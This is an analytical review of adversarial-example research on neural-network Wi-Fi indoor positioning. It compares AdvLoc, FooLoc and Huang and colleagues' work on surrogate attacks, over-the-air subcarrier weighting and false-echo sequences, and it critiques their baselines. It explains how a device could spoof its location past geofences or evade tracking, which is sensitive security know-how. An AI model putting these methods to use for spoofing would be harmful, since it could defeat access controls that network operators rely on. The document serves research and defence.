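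A positioning system that returns coordinates reveals more per query than a classifier that returns a label. In the corridor example, the attacker could query the unchanged measurement, then raise one RSS value at a time by 1 decibel and see how far the estimate moves. Five queries would reveal all four weights, including their signs, and the attack would match the white-box shift of 2.8 metres. With 112 inputs, the same procedure takes 113 queries for each gradient, if the answers are precise and free of noise. It also requires an interface that accepts any measurements the attacker submits, which only some services in use offer. If the network takes its own measurements from the device's transmissions, the attacker can't set the inputs one by one, and the radio channel may change between queries.

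## A surrogate with a different architecture: the AdvLoc experiments

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Floor Classification and Indoor Localization*, Patil, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked a network that estimates positions from Wi-Fi RSS. Their white-box FGSM perturbations raised its mean error from 11.83 to 170.41 metres. Three of the four authors then worked on the AdvLoc study, in which Wang and colleagues used CSI instead of RSS and added an attacker who does not know the target model's parameters.

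### Two rooms and two networks

The researchers used two laptops with Intel 5300 network cards, one acting as the access point and the other as the mobile device. The card reports CSI for 30 subcarriers on each of three antennas. They used this data to build the 30 by 30 by 3 arrays described earlier, which they call CSI tensors.

The AdvLoc experiments took place at two sites at Auburn University. One was a straight, unobstructed corridor, where most of the signal arrives by the direct path. The other was a computer laboratory, where tables, chairs and computer cases block most direct paths and the receiver picks up a mixture of reflections. Each site had a single access point and survey locations 1.8 metres apart.

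The target was ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, and the surrogate was ResNet-50, which has 50. Both are residual networks, a design from image recognition in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past it. Both also take the same tensors as input. An outside attacker who also had to guess the feature extraction would start with a surrogate less similar to the target.

The attacker starts with a small set of tensors and trains the surrogate on the target's outputs, using the Jacobian-based augmentation of Papernot and colleagues. Augmentation produces artificial tensors that no real location would generate, so the target has to accept finished tensors instead of taking its own measurements. The target also has to return a survey location as the label, whereas AdvLoc's position estimate is a weighted average over all survey locations. If an interface returned only coordinates, the attacker would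 have to infer the label, perhaps by taking the nearest survey location, and would need to know where the survey locations were.

### Six attacks borrowed from image recognition

Three of the attacks (FGSM, PGD and the momentum attack) follow the gradient within a fixed limit $\varepsilon$. Wang and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 1. Tensors displayed as images looked unchanged when $\varepsilon$ was below 0.4 and obviously distorted when it was above 0.5.

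DeepFool instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. Suppose a linear model chooses between two classes by the sign of $f(x) = w^{\mathsf T}x + b$. The shortest route to the boundary is

$$\eta^* = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w$$

If the score is 2 and the weight vector has length 4, the perturbation has length 0.5. For a neural network, DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current input, takes this step, and repeats until the class changes.

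The Carlini-Wagner attack also keeps the perturbation small, but it can demand a clearer win for the wrong class. In simplified notation, it minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\max\!\left\{\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\psi\right\}$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $t$ is the wrong class that the attack aims for. A larger $c$ puts more weight on success and less on keeping the perturbation small. The attack gains nothing more once class $t$ leads every other class by $\psi$, so a larger $\psi$ carries the input further past the boundary.

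The sixth attack, the spatial transformation method, shifts and rotates the input. A slightly rotated photograph is still a natural photograph, but rotating a CSI tensor mixes values from different subcarriers in a way that moving the device would not.

None of the six attacks was designed for positioning. Their objective is to make the network choose the wrong survey location, regardless of how far that location is from the right one.

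### Surveyed positions and new positions

Wang and colleagues tested the network on fresh measurements from the surveyed positions and on measurements from new positions that were not in its training data. Without an attack, the location error in the laboratory was 0.47 metres at surveyed positions and 2.28 metres at new ones.

White-box attacks greatly increased the error at surveyed positions. With $\varepsilon = 1$, FGSM raised the laboratory error there to 2.08 metres and the momentum attack raised it to 2.36 metres. At new positions, FGSM raised the error from 2.28 to 2.37 metres with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and to 2.61 metres with $\varepsilon = 1$. The system was slightly more accurate at surveyed positions under FGSM with $\varepsilon = 1$ than at new positions with no attack.

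The table gives the increase in location error relative to the same system without an attack. The surrogate column covers FGSM, PGD and the momentum attack together.

| Place | White-box FGSM | Largest increase from a surrogate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, surveyed positions | 1.61 m | large |
| Laboratory, new positions | 0.33 m | about 0.25 m |
| Corridor, surveyed positions | up to 0.32 m | about 0.3 m |
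| Corridor, new positions | 0.16 m on average | little change |

A simple example may explain why the two kinds of position differ so much. Suppose survey locations A and B are 1.8 metres apart, and an attack switches the network's answer from A to B. The error rises from 0 to 1.8 metres if the device is at A, but stays at 0.9 metres if the device is halfway between A and B, even though the classification has changed.

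The weighted average further limits the error an attack can cause. An attack that makes the network score every survey location about equally pulls the estimate towards the middle of the survey area, which in a single room is never very far away. The network of Patil and colleagues output longitude and latitude directly and covered three buildings, so neither a weighted average nor the walls of a room limited its error. Their 170 metres is therefore a poor guide to what AdvLoc's attacker could have achieved.

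New positions matter more in practice, because people rarely stand exactly where the survey measurements were taken. But surveyed positions are better for testing whether a perturbation transfers, because the network is mostly right there before the attack, so a drop in accuracy is easier to see.

### Did the surrogate attack fail?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the surrogate's perturbations "fail to mislead" the target in the corridor and have a negligible effect at new positions in the laboratory compared with the white-box attacks. For FGSM, the difference was smaller than these conclusions suggest. At new positions in the laboratory, the white-box attack added 0.33 metres of error and the surrogate attack added about 0.25 metres, three quarters as much. At surveyed positions in the corridor, the largest increase in error from a surrogate attack almost equalled the largest from white-box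 FGSM. Wang and colleagues also describe the surrogate attacks' performance at surveyed positions in the laboratory as outstanding.

The experiment mainly shows that FGSM adds little error to this system at new positions, whether or not the attacker has the target's parameters. Even with them, the attack adds only a third of a metre, so an attacker who uses the surrogate instead cannot lose much. This is still good for the user, who would hardly notice another 25 centimetres on top of 2.28 metres, but it is not much of a test of how well the surrogate imitates the target.

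Among the attacks crafted on the surrogate, FGSM had the largest effect at new positions in the laboratory, although PGD and the momentum attack were stronger in the white-box tests at surveyed positions. This is consistent with the overfitting seen in many-step attacks on image classifiers. Momentum usually reduces that overfitting, but apparently not enough here.

The optimisation attacks are a better test of transfer because their white-box effects were larger. With full knowledge of the model, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner each raised the error at new positions in the corridor from about 1.35 metres to more than 2, several times the increase from FGSM. DeepFool was also the most damaging attack in the laboratory. At surveyed positions there, the two optimisation attacks and the spatial transformation each cut classification accuracy from 90% to below 6.5%. When Wang and colleagues computed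 these three attacks on the surrogate, every location error was lower than in the white-box test, and they report that none of the three came close to its white-box performance.

This loss is unsurprising because DeepFool stops almost as soon as it crosses the surrogate's boundary. If the target's boundary lies 5% further away in the same direction, a perturbation that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary leaves the target's output unchanged. FGSM always uses the full perturbation allowed, so it may cross both boundaries. A larger $\psi$ in Carlini-Wagner could make up for the difference, but Wang and colleagues do not report the value they used, so the attack might have transferred better with a more suitable one.

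These results also undermine the idea that the corridor system is robust. Wang and colleagues argue that the strong direct path protects the network by making locations easy to tell apart. That may explain why fixed-size gradient steps did so little, but errors of more than 2 metres under DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner show that there were damaging perturbations the surrogate attack missed.

Like AdvLoc, *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) reports weak transfer between architectures. Its transferred attacks were far less effective than white-box attacks on networks that recognise activities or identify people.

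### What the experiment leaves open

AdvLoc has no random baseline, so the 75% figure for FGSM is not a retained share. If random perturbations of the same size added nothing to the error, the retained share would be about 75%. If they added 0.1 metres, it would fall to 65%, and if they added 0.2 metres, to 38%. At 0.25 metres, the surrogate attack would do no better than random perturbations.

It is hard to guess which of these is closest. By the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, random changes to a tensor's 2,700 values should have only about a fiftieth of the effect of following the gradient. But the 0.25-metre result comes from $\varepsilon = 1$, where the tensor is visibly distorted and the linear argument is least reliable. Results from other systems are mixed. Random perturbation caused most of the damage in the indoor experiment of Huang and colleagues. In *Exploring Adversarial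 Attacks on Learning-based Localization*, Mitchell, Smith and colleagues (2023) tested a different no-knowledge attack on a network that locates a transmitter from many sensors' RSS readings. They inserted one fake reading with a random position and a random but plausible strength, which increased the error in only about 10% of 3,000 tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also built a surrogate, but they did so to get a usable gradient. Their target picks the brightest point on an output map, a step that has no such gradient, so they added layers that output coordinates and trained this version on the target's own training data. Their attacker knew the transmitter's position and every sensor reading, a situation they call "extremely unrealistic" and use as an upper limit. In AdvLoc, the surrogate stands in for knowledge the attacker lacks, so the missing baseline is a bigger problem.

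Wang and colleagues also do not give the size of the starting set or the number of queries, both of which affect how much effort the attack takes. They do not report how often the surrogate and the target agreed either, so a reader cannot tell whether the surrogate had learned much. A poorly trained surrogate would make the target look more robust than it is.

For the optimisation attacks and the spatial transformation, Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the difference in architecture between the ResNet-50 surrogate and the ResNet-18 target. But the surrogate was also trained on limited data, and an experiment with only one surrogate cannot separate the two causes. Two more surrogates would have helped to do so. A ResNet-18 trained on the target's answers would have differed from the target only in its training data, and a ResNet-50 trained on the original survey would have differed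 only in its architecture.

The effect of an attack also depends on the target network. Wang and colleagues ran white-box attacks on a simpler network with three convolutional layers, which was far more fragile than ResNet-18. In the corridor, its accuracy at surveyed positions fell from 100% to zero at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, whereas ResNet-18 still classified 65% of measurements correctly under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 1$. A surrogate attack might have done much more harm to the simpler network, but Wang and colleagues did not report one.

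### An attacker already inside the device

Wang and colleagues consider attacks at the access point, in the radio channel and on the user's device. They regard access points as comparatively well protected, and the channel would alter a perturbation sent over the air. They therefore place the attacker on the user's device, which malware or phishing could compromise. There the perturbation is added after the radio measurement, so the channel cannot distort it and the attacker can set each value separately. Xiao and colleagues later called additive perturbations of CSI measurements impractical and turned to perturbations sent by radio.

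Such an attacker has easier options than training a surrogate. If the network runs on the device, malware that can rewrite its input may also be able to copy its parameters, which would make the attack white-box. The malware might also replace the reported coordinates directly, which would allow any false position and leave no telltale distortion in the tensor. AdvLoc's black-box scenario requires an attacker who can change the model's input but cannot read the model or change its output. Phone software can separate these permissions, but Wang and colleagues do not describe a system that does.

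The assumption makes more sense if the device sends its tensors to a server that holds the model. The attacker then cannot access the parameters or the calculation, but could use the server's replies as labels to train a surrogate. However, an attacker who had once measured the CSI at the desired false location could send that recording instead. Because the recording is a genuine measurement, the server would probably return roughly that location. A surrogate attack is worth the trouble only if it works better than this replay, and AdvLoc does not compare the two.

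### Training on perturbed measurements

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the network more robust by adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed measurements with the correct labels alongside the originals. The training loss is

$$\tilde L = \gamma\,L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\gamma)\,L(\theta, x+\eta, y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $y$ is the correct survey location and $\eta$ is a perturbation computed on the network. They set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which gives the two terms equal weight, and trained separate networks with FGSM, PGD and momentum perturbations.

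FGSM training worked very well against FGSM attacks. At surveyed positions in the laboratory with $\varepsilon = 1$, it cut the error under attack from 2.08 to 0.70 metres and raised accuracy from 36% to 80%. At new positions, the attack added only about 0.04 metres to the error after this training. PGD and momentum training improved accuracy against the matching attacks by more than 25 percentage points on average, but they did not reduce the errors at new positions in the laboratory. In the corridor, all three kinds of training helped at both surveyed and new positions.

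The trained network's accuracy under FGSM attack fell to about 74% at some smaller value of $\varepsilon$ but was 80% at $\varepsilon = 1$, which casts doubt on the FGSM result. An attacker allowed a larger perturbation can always use a smaller one, so the best possible attack cannot get weaker as the limit rises. Training probably made the single FGSM step worse at finding the network's weaknesses, and a different attack might still find them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training against one kind of attack can leave a model vulnerable to others, but they do not report how the trained networks performed against DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner.

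They also say the training did no harm when there was no attack, because classification accuracy at surveyed positions stayed very close to the original. Huang and colleagues measured distance errors on a separately recorded test set and found that adversarial training made unattacked positioning less accurate. AdvLoc's accuracy comparison could have missed a similar loss of accuracy at new positions.

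## An attack sent over the air: FooLoc

AdvLoc's attacker is inside the device and can change each number in a measurement separately. Xiao and colleagues designed FooLoc for an attacker without that access. This attacker is a client of a Wi-Fi network whose access point locates devices from their transmissions, and it can influence the positioning network's input only by changing what it transmits.

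The FooLoc paper describes two uses for such an attack. Some networks use geofencing, which admits only devices inside a certain area, and a device outside could pretend to be within it. An access point might also use location to detect a Sybil attack, in which one device poses as many clients to take more than its share of bandwidth. If a dozen clients seem to be in the same spot, they are probably one device, so the attacker would want to make them appear spread out.

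### One weight for each frequency

Suppose the device sends $\gamma_k s_k$ on subcarrier $k$ instead of $s_k$, the training signal that the access point expects. If $h_{n,k}$ is the true channel to antenna $n$, that antenna receives the product of all three factors. The access point still divides by $s_k$ to estimate the channel, so it gets

$$\hat h_{n,k} = \gamma_k h_{n,k}$$

The device has multiplied the channel value by $\gamma_k$. The weight is the same for every antenna, because the device sends one signal that all the antennas receive. FooLoc's target network uses only CSI amplitudes, which a positive weight scales by the same factor as the complex channel values.

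Take three subcarriers with amplitudes (1.0, 0.8, 0.6) and weights (1.10, 0.95, 0.90). The access point measures (1.10, 0.76, 0.54). The changes are 0.10, −0.04 and −0.06, so

$$\mathrm{PSR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\sqrt{0.10^2+0.04^2+0.06^2}}{\sqrt{1.0^2+0.8^2+0.6^2}} = 20\log_{10}\frac{0.123}{1.414} \approx -21\ \text{decibels}$$

If a second antenna had amplitudes (0.5, 0.9, 0.7), the same weights would change them to (0.55, 0.855, 0.63). The first antenna's amplitude on the first subcarrier is twice the second antenna's both before and after the attack, and no choice of weights can change that ratio.

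Adding a chosen perturbation, as most attacks on image classifiers do, is therefore impractical. To add $r$ to a channel value $h$, the device would need the weight $1 + r/h$, which it can't calculate without knowing $h$. With two receiving antennas, a single weight would also have to produce the desired change at each antenna, which is usually impossible.

The shared weight also rules out an older kind of spoofing, in which the attacker turns its own CSI into the CSI of another place. Suppose one subcarrier has amplitudes of 1.0 and 0.8 at the two antennas, and a device at the false location would produce 1.2 and 0.4. The attacker would need a weight of 1.2 for the first antenna and 0.5 for the second, but the same weight applies to both. Such spoofing can work against an access point with one antenna, but if the access point has several, a single-antenna attacker has to find weights that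 mislead the network without reproducing the other location's CSI.

Two experiments with real radios support the multiplication model. Portner, Gringoli and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Story*, scaled each subcarrier at the transmitter to test how accurately Wi-Fi receivers report CSI. They note that a receiver cannot distinguish this scaling from a change in the channel. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*, set the weight on one subcarrier to 0.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and the measured amplitude changed by factors of 0.54, 1.43, 1.97, 2.48 and 3.01. Most of these factors are close to the weights, but the discrepancies of 9% at 0.5 and 4% at 1.5 would matter for FooLoc if they also occurred near 1, because FooLoc changes each amplitude by less than 15%.

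### Keeping the message readable

The access point also uses its channel estimate to decode the payload, the part of the packet that carries the message. If the device altered only the training signal, this estimate would no longer match the channel that the payload passes through. Suppose the channel value is 0.8 and the device halves the training signal, so the access point estimates a channel of 0.4. A payload symbol of 1 arrives as 0.8, and the access point divides it by 0.4 and gets 2 instead of 1.

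FooLoc avoids this by multiplying the payload by the same weights. The symbol then arrives as 0.4, and the division gives 1. Any payload symbol $u_k$ reaches the antenna multiplied by the weight and the channel, and the access point divides by an estimate made up of the same two factors, which leaves $u_k$. The access point therefore decodes the message correctly while passing false CSI to the positioning network. This calculation leaves out noise. A weight of 0.85 makes a subcarrier about 1.4 decibels weaker relative to the noise, which should matter only on a poor connection. Xiao and colleagues do not report packet errors from their radio test. Li and colleagues, whose attack scales the training symbols, found in simulation that packet errors became more frequent as they reduced the weight from 1 towards 0.05.

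### Downlink CSI in place of uplink CSI

To choose good weights, the attacker needs to know roughly what CSI the network will receive. The access point measures that CSI on the uplink and does not send it to the device. But the device can measure the downlink CSI from the packets the access point regularly broadcasts to announce its presence and from the acknowledgments it sends.

A signal from the access point to the device meets the same walls and furniture as one going the other way. Xiao and colleagues compared the two directions using two ordinary Wi-Fi access points, one fixed and the other placed at three spots in turn. At each spot, the uplink and downlink CSI curves had similar shapes. Curves from different spots were more alike when the spots were closer together.

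The measured values do not match exactly. Jiang, Čirkić and colleagues explain that the channel through the air is the same in both directions while the surroundings stay unchanged, provided the two directions take turns on one frequency, as in Wi-Fi. But the transmitting and receiving circuits are different, and each affects the measurement in its own way.

Portner and colleagues studied the receiver's part of this mismatch by sending identical signals through cables to eight receivers of six models. Each receiver distorted the CSI across the subcarriers in a characteristic pattern that barely changed over five days. Many receivers also adjusted their overall gain from packet to packet. Even two units of the same model differed slightly.

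FooLoc's experiments largely avoided the problem, because the access point and the attacker used the same model of router in one test and the same model of radio board in the other. An attacker with a phone would usually have different hardware from the access point. How much this would weaken the attack is unknown, but changing receivers seriously affected a network that Portner and colleagues trained to recognise human activities. They trained it on CSI from a research radio, and its accuracy was below 60% on every other receiver. Removing the overall gain raised accuracy to more than 82% for every pair of devices, and correcting the pattern across subcarriers did not notably improve it further. Positioning may be more sensitive to that pattern, because fingerprinting relies on the pattern itself, whereas activity recognition relies mostly on how CSI changes over time, which a constant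 distortion hardly affects.

### Finding the weights

The attacker stays at one spot, collects downlink measurements there, and searches for a single set of weights that works on all of them. Noise makes each measurement slightly different, so weights fitted to just one might fail on the next, and the attacker never sees the uplink measurement that the positioning system will use.

For a targeted attack, let $p$ be the attacker's true location, $q$ the false one it wants, and $X$ a downlink measurement. With $\gamma\odot X$ for the measurement after weighting and $[a]^+$ for the larger of $a$ and zero, FooLoc minimises

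$$\operatorname{average}_{X}\,\big[\,\lVert f(\gamma\odot X) - q\rVert - d_{max}\,\big]^+ + \beta\,\lVert\Delta\gamma\rVert_2 \qquad\text{subject to } |\gamma_k - 1| < 0.15$$

The first term measures how far the estimates are outside the acceptable circle around $q$. If $d_{max}$ is 0.75 metres, an estimate 2 metres from $q$ contributes 1.25, while one 0.5 metres away contributes nothing. The search can therefore concentrate on measurements whose estimates are still outside the circle. For an untargeted attack, the first term becomes $[\,d_{min} - \lVert f(\gamma\odot X) - p\rVert\,]^+$, which reaches zero once the estimate is at least $d_{min}$ from the true location $p$. Moving the estimate further away does not reduce the term, so the errors FooLoc produces may be smaller than the largest it could achieve.

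The second term contains the differences $\Delta\gamma$ between the weights of neighbouring subcarriers, and $\beta$ sets its importance. The term favours weights that vary gradually, so that the altered CSI keeps the general shape of the original. Equal weights would be the smoothest, but they would not fool either target network, because they change only the signal's overall strength and both networks normalise their input.

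To keep every weight within the limit, FooLoc writes it as

$$\gamma_k = 1 + 0.15\tanh(\xi_k)$$

and searches over $\xi_k$ instead. The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so $\xi_k$ can take any value. A value of 0 gives a weight of 1, and a value of 1 gives about 1.11. The search starts from random values and follows the gradient through the positioning network or, in the black-box test, through a surrogate.

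### The meeting room: recorded measurements

The first experiment took place in a meeting room measuring 12 by 18 metres. One router with two antennas served as the access point, and another with one antenna served as the client. Each measurement covered 56 subcarriers for each of the two antenna pairs, giving 112 amplitudes, which the attack controlled with only 56 weights.

Xiao and colleagues surveyed 40 spots, 1.5 metres apart, and trained the positioning networks on 10,000 uplink measurements from them. They then moved the client to 40 other spots nearby and recorded 10,000 measurements in each direction. They calculated the attacker's weights from the downlink measurements. To test the weights, they multiplied the uplink measurements by them on a computer, so nobody transmitted a perturbed signal in this experiment.

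They attacked two networks. One had six fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The other had three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Before the attack, the networks' median errors were 0.60 and 0.54 metres, respectively.

After the untargeted attack, the median errors were 3.30 metres for the fully connected network and 3.45 metres for the convolutional one. An attempt counted as successful if the error exceeded the usual 90th-percentile error by at least 0.75 metres, and more than 92% of attempts succeeded. The perturbations measured about −19 decibels relative to the signal, or 11% of its amplitude, which is roughly three quarters of the 15% limit.

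Targeted attacks succeeded in 74.1% of attempts on the fully connected network and 71.8% on the convolutional one. Without an attack, only 0.1% of estimates fell within 0.75 metres of the chosen false location, so the attack caused almost all of these successes. In one example, the altered CSI closely resembled the original and looked very different from genuine CSI at the false location, yet the network placed 99.6% of the altered measurements within 0.75 metres of it.

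However, the false locations were fairly close to the true ones. For each true spot, the researchers chose the nearest spots beyond the usual range of error. The attack reduced the median distance between the estimated location and the chosen spot from about 1.6 metres to about 0.55 metres. A shift that small might be enough for an attacker just outside a geofence, but the researchers did not test whether a device at one end of the room could appear to be at the other.

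These results come from attackers who knew the model's parameters but had to use downlink CSI in place of uplink CSI. Xiao and colleagues do not report how well the attack would have worked with weights calculated from uplink CSI, so the effect of the substitution is unclear.

### The corridor: perturbed signals on the air

In the second experiment, the client did transmit the altered signals. Xiao and colleagues used two programmable research radios in a corridor with a staircase at one end, where people often passed. The access point again had two antennas and the client had one, but they now operated at 5 gigahertz with 52 subcarriers. Xiao and colleagues trained the positioning networks on 1,000 uplink measurements from each of ten surveyed spots 0.6 metres apart. The attacker worked from ten other spots.

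At each of these, it calculated the weights from downlink measurements, applied them to its training signal and transmitted the result. The researchers fed the access point's CSI measurements directly into the two networks. For targeted attacks, they chose a false location 1.8 metres away and required the estimate to fall within 0.3 metres of it.

| White-box test | Target network | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
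|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting room, recorded | Fully connected | 74.1% | 94.4% |
| Meeting room, recorded | Convolutional | 71.8% | 92.4% |
| Corridor, transmitted | Fully connected | 65.7% | over 99% |
| Corridor, transmitted | Convolutional | 77.5% | over 99% |

The corridor results show that the perturbation can survive noise and the receiver's processing. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* describes the worst-case over-the-air attack as mathematically intractable, because gain control and synchronisation in the receiver do not yield usable gradients, and it perturbs the CSI digitally instead. FooLoc leaves these steps out of its calculation. Its weights may fall short of the worst case, but they still moved most estimates to a chosen spot.

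The table does not show how much transmission reduced the attack's success, because the rooms, radios, frequencies and success thresholds all differed. The corridor experiment also did not test random weights as a baseline. This matters mainly for the untargeted success rate of over 99%, because random weights might also have pushed many estimates past the threshold. They would be much less likely to move an estimate to within 0.3 metres of a chosen spot.

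### The black-box test

Xiao and colleagues then gave the attacker a surrogate model instead of the target's parameters. They reused the recorded measurements from the meeting room and tested only untargeted attacks. When the target was the fully connected network, the surrogate was the convolutional one, and vice versa. They trained the target on uplink measurements from the 40 surveyed spots and the surrogate on the attacker's downlink measurements from the 40 other spots. The attacker sent no queries to the target.

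On both networks, the attack had lower success rates and caused smaller median errors than in the white-box test. The researchers also compared it with their three random attackers, whose limits were 15%, 30% and 45%, averaging the results of ten runs for each.

The surrogate attack beat the strongest random attacker, the one with the 45% limit, on the fully connected network and did about as well on the convolutional one. It did so with at most a third of the power. The random attacker's weights, spread evenly between 0.55 and 1.45, produce a perturbation with about 6.8% of the signal's power, whereas FooLoc's limit caps its perturbation at 2.25%.

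A random perturbation of equal power would have a limit below 30%, and the random attackers did worse than this with the smaller limits. The surrogate therefore kept part of the white-box advantage on both networks. This is better evidence of transfer than AdvLoc's, because AdvLoc has no random baseline.

An attacker who does not care about stealth gains little from using FooLoc against the convolutional network. Choosing weights at random from a wider range gives about the same result and requires no surrogate, survey or knowledge of the model. Xiao and colleagues argue that FooLoc is stealthier because its perturbations are smaller and smoother, but they did not test whether an operator's detector would catch either attack.

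The smoothness of FooLoc's weights also complicates the comparison with random weights. The random weights jumped independently from one subcarrier to the next, while FooLoc's varied gradually. Genuine CSI tends to vary gradually too, and a network trained on it may respond more strongly to gradual changes than to jagged ones. An attacker without a model could generate smooth random weights just as easily. If smooth random weights moved the estimate further than jagged ones of the same power, some of the surrogate's apparent advantage would come from the shape of its perturbations rather than from what it had learned about the room.

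### How much the black-box attacker had

The surrogate attacker did not know the target's parameters or architecture, but it had 10,000 downlink measurements from the same room, each labelled with the position where the client had recorded it. It launched its attacks from the same 40 spots where these measurements were taken, so the surrogate had learned from the places where it needed to be accurate.

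The two networks also had much in common. Both took normalised CSI amplitudes and returned two coordinates, so the attacker had the right input format and feature extraction. Their architectures differed less than their names suggest, because the convolutional layers used 1-by-1 filters. These filters process each subcarrier separately, so the network first combined information from different subcarriers in its fully connected layers. A convolutional network with wider filters, or one that used arrival angles instead of amplitudes, would have been a harder test.

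The surrogate differed from the target in its architecture, its survey spots and the direction of its CSI, so, as in AdvLoc, the test cannot show how much each difference contributed to the loss.

The restriction to untargeted attacks matters most for the geofencing scenario. A device outside the permitted area has to make the network place it inside, which requires a targeted attack because a large error in the wrong direction would not help. Targeted attacks rarely transferred between image classifiers. The targeted success rates of 66% to 78% all come from attackers who knew the model's parameters, so they are weak evidence of what an attacker without that knowledge could do.

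The researchers also did not send a surrogate's perturbations over the air. The corridor test exposed the weights to noise and hardware effects, and the black-box test applied them to an unfamiliar network, but an outside attacker would face both problems at once. Weights that barely push the estimate past the threshold on recorded data might fail once the radio channel distorts them.

How hard the survey is to obtain depends on the attacker's access to the building. Xiao and colleagues suggest using a robot vacuum cleaner, which could collect Wi-Fi measurements as it moves around. An employee or regular visitor could do much the same with a laptop. But an attacker kept out of the building by a geofence would have little chance to record thousands of labelled measurements inside it.

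## A surrogate trained at another receiver or in a simulator

FooLoc trained its surrogate on a survey of the target's room, made with signals from the target's access point. Huang and colleagues tested surrogates that had less in common with the target. They trained one on simulated radio channels for the outdoor tests and another on measurements from an access point on the opposite side of the room for the indoor tests.

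Their attacker is a phone user who does not want to be located. A record of someone's movements can reveal where they live, whether they often visit a specialist clinic, and when their home is empty. Phone settings can stop an app from reading GPS coordinates, but they can't stop nearby receivers from measuring CSI, which the network needs to decode the phone's data. The user can only change what the phone transmits. Almost any wrong location protects the user, so all the attacks are untargeted.

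### Adding false echoes

Engineers describe a radio channel by its impulse response, the list of echoes that a receiver would hear after a single short pulse. Huang and colleagues convolve the transmitted signal with a short sequence $\bar p$. In effect, the phone sends several overlapping copies of its signal, each one sample later than the last and each scaled by one number from the sequence. The receiver hears the echoes of every copy and can only estimate the combined response

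$$\bar c = \bar h * \bar p$$

where $\bar h$ is the true impulse response.

Suppose the true channel has a direct path of strength 1 and an echo of strength 0.5 one sample later, and the phone uses the sequence (0.8, 0.6). The receiver measures (0.8, 1.0, 0.3). The channel seems to have three paths instead of two, and the strongest arrives one sample late. At the outdoor test's 20-megahertz bandwidth, one sample lasts about 50 nanoseconds, and a radio signal travels 15 metres in that time.

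In the frequency domain, the sequence multiplies the channel value on each subcarrier by a factor shared by all receiving antennas, as FooLoc's weights do. But these factors are complex, so they change the phase as well as the amplitude. They also vary gradually from one subcarrier to the next because a short sequence can't produce abrupt changes, whereas FooLoc needed a penalty term to encourage this. The phone uses the same sequence for the whole packet, so the receiver's channel estimate still fits the message and decoding works.

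The length of the sequence is limited by the cyclic prefix, a copy of the last $C$ samples of each block that the transmitter sends before the block itself. Late echoes of the previous block fall into this prefix, which the receiver discards. If the echoes last longer than the prefix, the subcarriers start to interfere with one another. For a channel of $L$ samples and a sequence of $L_p$, Huang and colleagues therefore require

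$$L + L_p \le C + 1$$

For example, with a 64-sample prefix and a 40-sample channel, the sequence can have up to 25 samples. Methods that choose a factor for each subcarrier independently generally correspond to a sequence as long as the whole block, which exceeds this limit.

The sequence must also have unit norm, $\lVert\bar p\rVert = 1$, so that the phone transmits no more power than before. Nothing else limits the size of the perturbation. FooLoc changed each amplitude by less than 15%, but when Huang and colleagues draw a sequence of eight samples at random, the strongest of the eight resulting copies of the signal carries only about 30% of the energy on average. A change this large can cause large positioning errors even without a model to guide it.

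### Four attacks and what each one needs

Let $H$ be the CSI that the receiver would measure without an attack, $H[\bar p]$ the CSI after the phone applies the sequence, and $f$ the positioning system, including its feature extraction. The attacker looks for the sequence that moves the estimate furthest:

$$\max_{\bar p}\ \lVert f(H) - f(H[\bar p])\rVert^2 \qquad\text{subject to } \lVert\bar p\rVert = 1$$

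The search follows the gradient and rescales the sequence to unit length as it goes. The attacker can add a term $\lambda R$, where $R$ is the data rate, to avoid sequences that slow the connection too much.

The white-box attack solves this problem with the real network and the real CSI. The transfer attack replaces the network with a surrogate but keeps the CSI. For the pool attack, the user computes sequences in advance for randomly selected locations in the area, then picks one at random. The random attack draws the amplitude and phase of every sample from uniform distributions and rescales the result.

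| Attack | Network used to compute the sequence | Feature extraction | CSI of the current transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | target | yes | yes |
| Transfer | surrogate | yes | yes |
| Pool | not stated | yes | no |
| Random | none | no | no |

The transfer attack is grey-box because it uses the receiver's CSI estimate and the target's feature extraction. Huang and colleagues note that a phone could obtain the CSI from the downlink if the uplink and downlink share a frequency. But uplink and downlink measurements still differ, and the experiments did not include this mismatch.

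The pool attack is harder to classify because Huang and colleagues do not say whether they computed the pool on the target network or on the surrogate. If they used the target network, the attacker needs its parameters beforehand and lacks only the current CSI. If they used the surrogate, the pool attack comes closest to what an outsider could do.

The random attack has the same length and power as the others, which makes it a fairer baseline than FooLoc's random weights.

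### Outdoors: a surrogate trained on simulated channels

The outdoor test used 22,128 CSI measurements from a data competition, with GPS positions as the true locations. A transmitter moved around a large suburban area while a 64-antenna base station on a high building complex recorded its signal. Huang and colleagues applied the sequences to these recordings on a computer, so no phone transmitted a perturbed signal.

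Without an attack, the mean error was about 23 metres but the median was only 4, because a minority of estimates were far off. Under attack, the errors grew quickly with the length of the sequence and levelled off towards 16 samples. The white-box attack caused the largest errors, while the transfer and pool attacks caused only slightly larger errors than random sequences. The attacks without full knowledge could still cause errors of more than 90 metres.

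None of the attacks hid the user completely. With sequences of 16 samples, the estimates under the white-box attack still broadly followed the true positions, so an operator could tell roughly which part of the area the phone was in.

The surrogate was trained on channels simulated with QuaDRiGa, which Fraunhofer HHI's *Channel Modeling* describes as a three-dimensional geometry-based stochastic channel model. "Stochastic" means the simulator places groups of reflecting objects at random, with statistics that suit a type of environment. Huang and colleagues chose the "urban micro" type and entered the real base station's position, frequency and bandwidth. The simulated channels therefore had the right distances and directions to the base station, but their reflections did not come from the suburb's actual buildings.

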